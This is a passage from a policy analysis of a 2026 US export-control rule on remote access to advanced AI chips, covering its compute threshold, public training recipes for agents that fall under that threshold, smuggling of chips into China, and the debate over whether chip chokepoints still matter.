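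BIS also warned that training such models could put a foreign company on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, even if the company had not violated the EAR. That threat could deter a data centre that needs to keep buying American chips, but would matter less to one that already relies on Chinese chips.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia even though sending it the same chips in China required a licence. BIS's earlier advice on cloud services also covered rented computing capacity, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule, in force since 19 November, controls the supply and use of the chips in the data centre but does not reclassify the rental as an export.

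Under the new section 744.24, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips and certain related items to a data centre if they know the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a restricted company. A restricted company is one that is based in Macau or a country under a United States arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is based there. This definition includes a Singaporean subsidiary of a company in Shanghai but not an independent Singaporean company. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and exporters to check their customers' indirect ownership.

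The rule also applies when a data centre changes how it uses chips it already has. If an operator in Thailand buys chips to serve local banks and later rents a large number of them to a Chinese laboratory, the operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS reviews applications case by case.

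The model's purpose generally does not matter, with an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. Training an agent to fill in tax forms would therefore count towards the limit just as training one to find software flaws would.

Because the rule controls exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, it does not seem to cover chips that stay in an American data centre. Section 744.24 would not cover a Chinese company that rents computing power in Oregon, but the supplier would still have to consider the restrictions on military-intelligence uses.

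#### How much is significant?

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster. TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

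A data centre can therefore provide a restricted company with about 760 H100s before it reaches the threshold. The number is smaller for newer chips, because each has a higher TPP.

One licence exception in the diffusion rule let a single recipient get chips totalling 26,900,000 TPP a year as a "low" amount of computing power, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The new threshold for significant computing power is less than half of that, though the older figure applied to chips that a recipient would possess and could add to every year.

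The capacity of data centres that share resources and balance work as a single system is counted together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a job among them. It is less clear whether computing power provided to different customers is also added together. Wiley describes the threshold as computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural and says that how capacity adds up is a key issue for public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. If all restricted customers at a data centre count together, the operator could refuse a start-up that wants 50 chips because a larger Chinese company is already renting 740.

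### Which users would a chip control miss?

Reinforcement learning needs computing power that a published recipe does not supply, and most laboratories also need trial runs to adapt a recipe to their own model. A company with fewer chips than its competitors will take longer to get results from the same paper.

How much longer depends on what the company wants to train. If 760 H100s run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, which is fairly optimistic for a large model, they perform about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day. Repeating the main training of Kimi K2, about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, would then take nearly four months, and repeating GLM-5's would take about nine. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the old American rule and China's draft, would take more than ten years.

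The rule is therefore a serious obstacle for a Chinese company that wants to train one of the largest models from scratch on rented foreign chips. But someone who wants to train an agent can often skip the most expensive stage by downloading an open-weight model. Three public accounts of reinforcement learning on existing models show how much less computing power this can take:

- **A small coding agent.** In July 2025 the Agentica project and the company Together AI released DeepSWE, an agent that fixes software bugs, along with its data and training code. They started with an open model of 32 billion parameters and trained it on about 4,500 tasks, using 64 H100s for six days. This is about 8 per cent of the threshold. At $3 per chip per hour, the final run would cost less than $30,000.
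- **A large reasoning model.** DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that it used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, and for another 80 hours to train R1. The H800 has about the same TPP as the H100, so the cluster was at roughly two-thirds of the threshold.
- **A large model with agent skills.** DeepSeek spent more than 10 per cent of its pre-training cost on the later training of V3.2. If the base is the roughly 2.7 million chip-hours for pre-training the earlier V3 model, that is at least 270,000 chip-hours, or about 15 days on 760 chips.

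These figures leave out failed experiments, and the last is only a lower bound. Developers of the strongest agents may also spend far more on reinforcement learning than DeepSeek did in 2025. Still, a restricted company could repeat any of the three final runs without renting more than the threshold allows.

| User | Effect of the remote-access rule |
|---|---|
| Chinese company training a 10²⁶-operation model from scratch on rented foreign chips | Severe, unless it gets a licence |
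| Chinese company repeating Kimi K2's main training | Possible within the threshold, but slow |
| Chinese start-up adapting an open model with 64 chips | Little or none |
| Criminal group using a company based in a country the rule does not cover | None |
| Chinese laboratory using chips made in China | None |

Some of these users could still break other rules. In the same May 2025 announcement, BIS warned that certain Huawei Ascend chips might have been made in violation of American export controls. But enforcing those controls against a laboratory inside China is much harder than stopping a shipment of American chips, and a criminal group renting a few dozen chips under a false name would be difficult to notice.

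### Where do controls still work?

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (September 2026), Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, accepts that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, the places where a government can still cut off something people need.

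Export controls can still reach the means of using a training method after the method is public. A rule against sending a published paper to Beijing achieves nothing, but a data centre operator can refuse to rent thousands of chips to a customer, and an engineer can refuse to help. Both have something to lose if they break the rules, whereas a government may not be able to identify everyone who downloads a file.

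Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* is more sceptical of chokepoint strategies. It accepts that export controls, especially on chipmaking equipment, can delay competitors and impose real costs, but argues that they can no longer determine which country leads in AI. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. The article argues that if the United States restricted its own open releases, developers elsewhere would build on Chinese models instead.

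These figures are good evidence that models have spread too widely for anyone to recall them. They are weaker evidence about chips, because most people who download or adapt a model need far less computing power than its original developer. The article also cautions that downloads do not translate directly into products or revenue. It focuses mainly on national leadership, while Khawam is concerned with reducing risks. A licence requirement could keep an American expert from helping a military-intelligence unit without affecting which country's models are most popular.

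Estimates of future computing power suggest that chip controls could have a large effect if the government enforced them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies. In its strict scenario, the government stops smuggling, enforces the remote-access rule and withdraws licences for Nvidia's H200 chips. The American advantage in 2027 then rises from six times to twelve times. By 2030 it could be from five to seventeen times, depending mostly on how quickly China expands its chip production.

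Current enforcement falls well short of that scenario. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five or six times the American price. The high price suggests that the controls make the servers scarce, but that a buyer with enough money can still get them. The markup burdens a laboratory that needs hundreds of servers much more than one that needs two.

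The total may still be large. In *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips. Any of the three public training recipes would need only a tiny fraction of them. According to Rhodium Group, Commerce added seven Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List on 23 November, including Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

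Even where controls only cause delay, people disagree about how much the delay matters. Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls argue that AI systems may soon build their own successors, so the United States has limited time to use its lead in computing power. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other opponents expect AI to develop more gradually, and argue that tighter controls would push China to become self-reliant sooner. If the supporters are right, slowing a large laboratory's use of a public method by a few months could matter a great deal.

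The case for delay is much weaker for small-scale misuse. A group that wants to turn an open model into a hacking agent may need only dozens of chips for a week, and can rent them without approaching the threshold. The rules on assistance are more relevant if the group needs an American expert, but they don't stop it from following a complete public recipe on its own.
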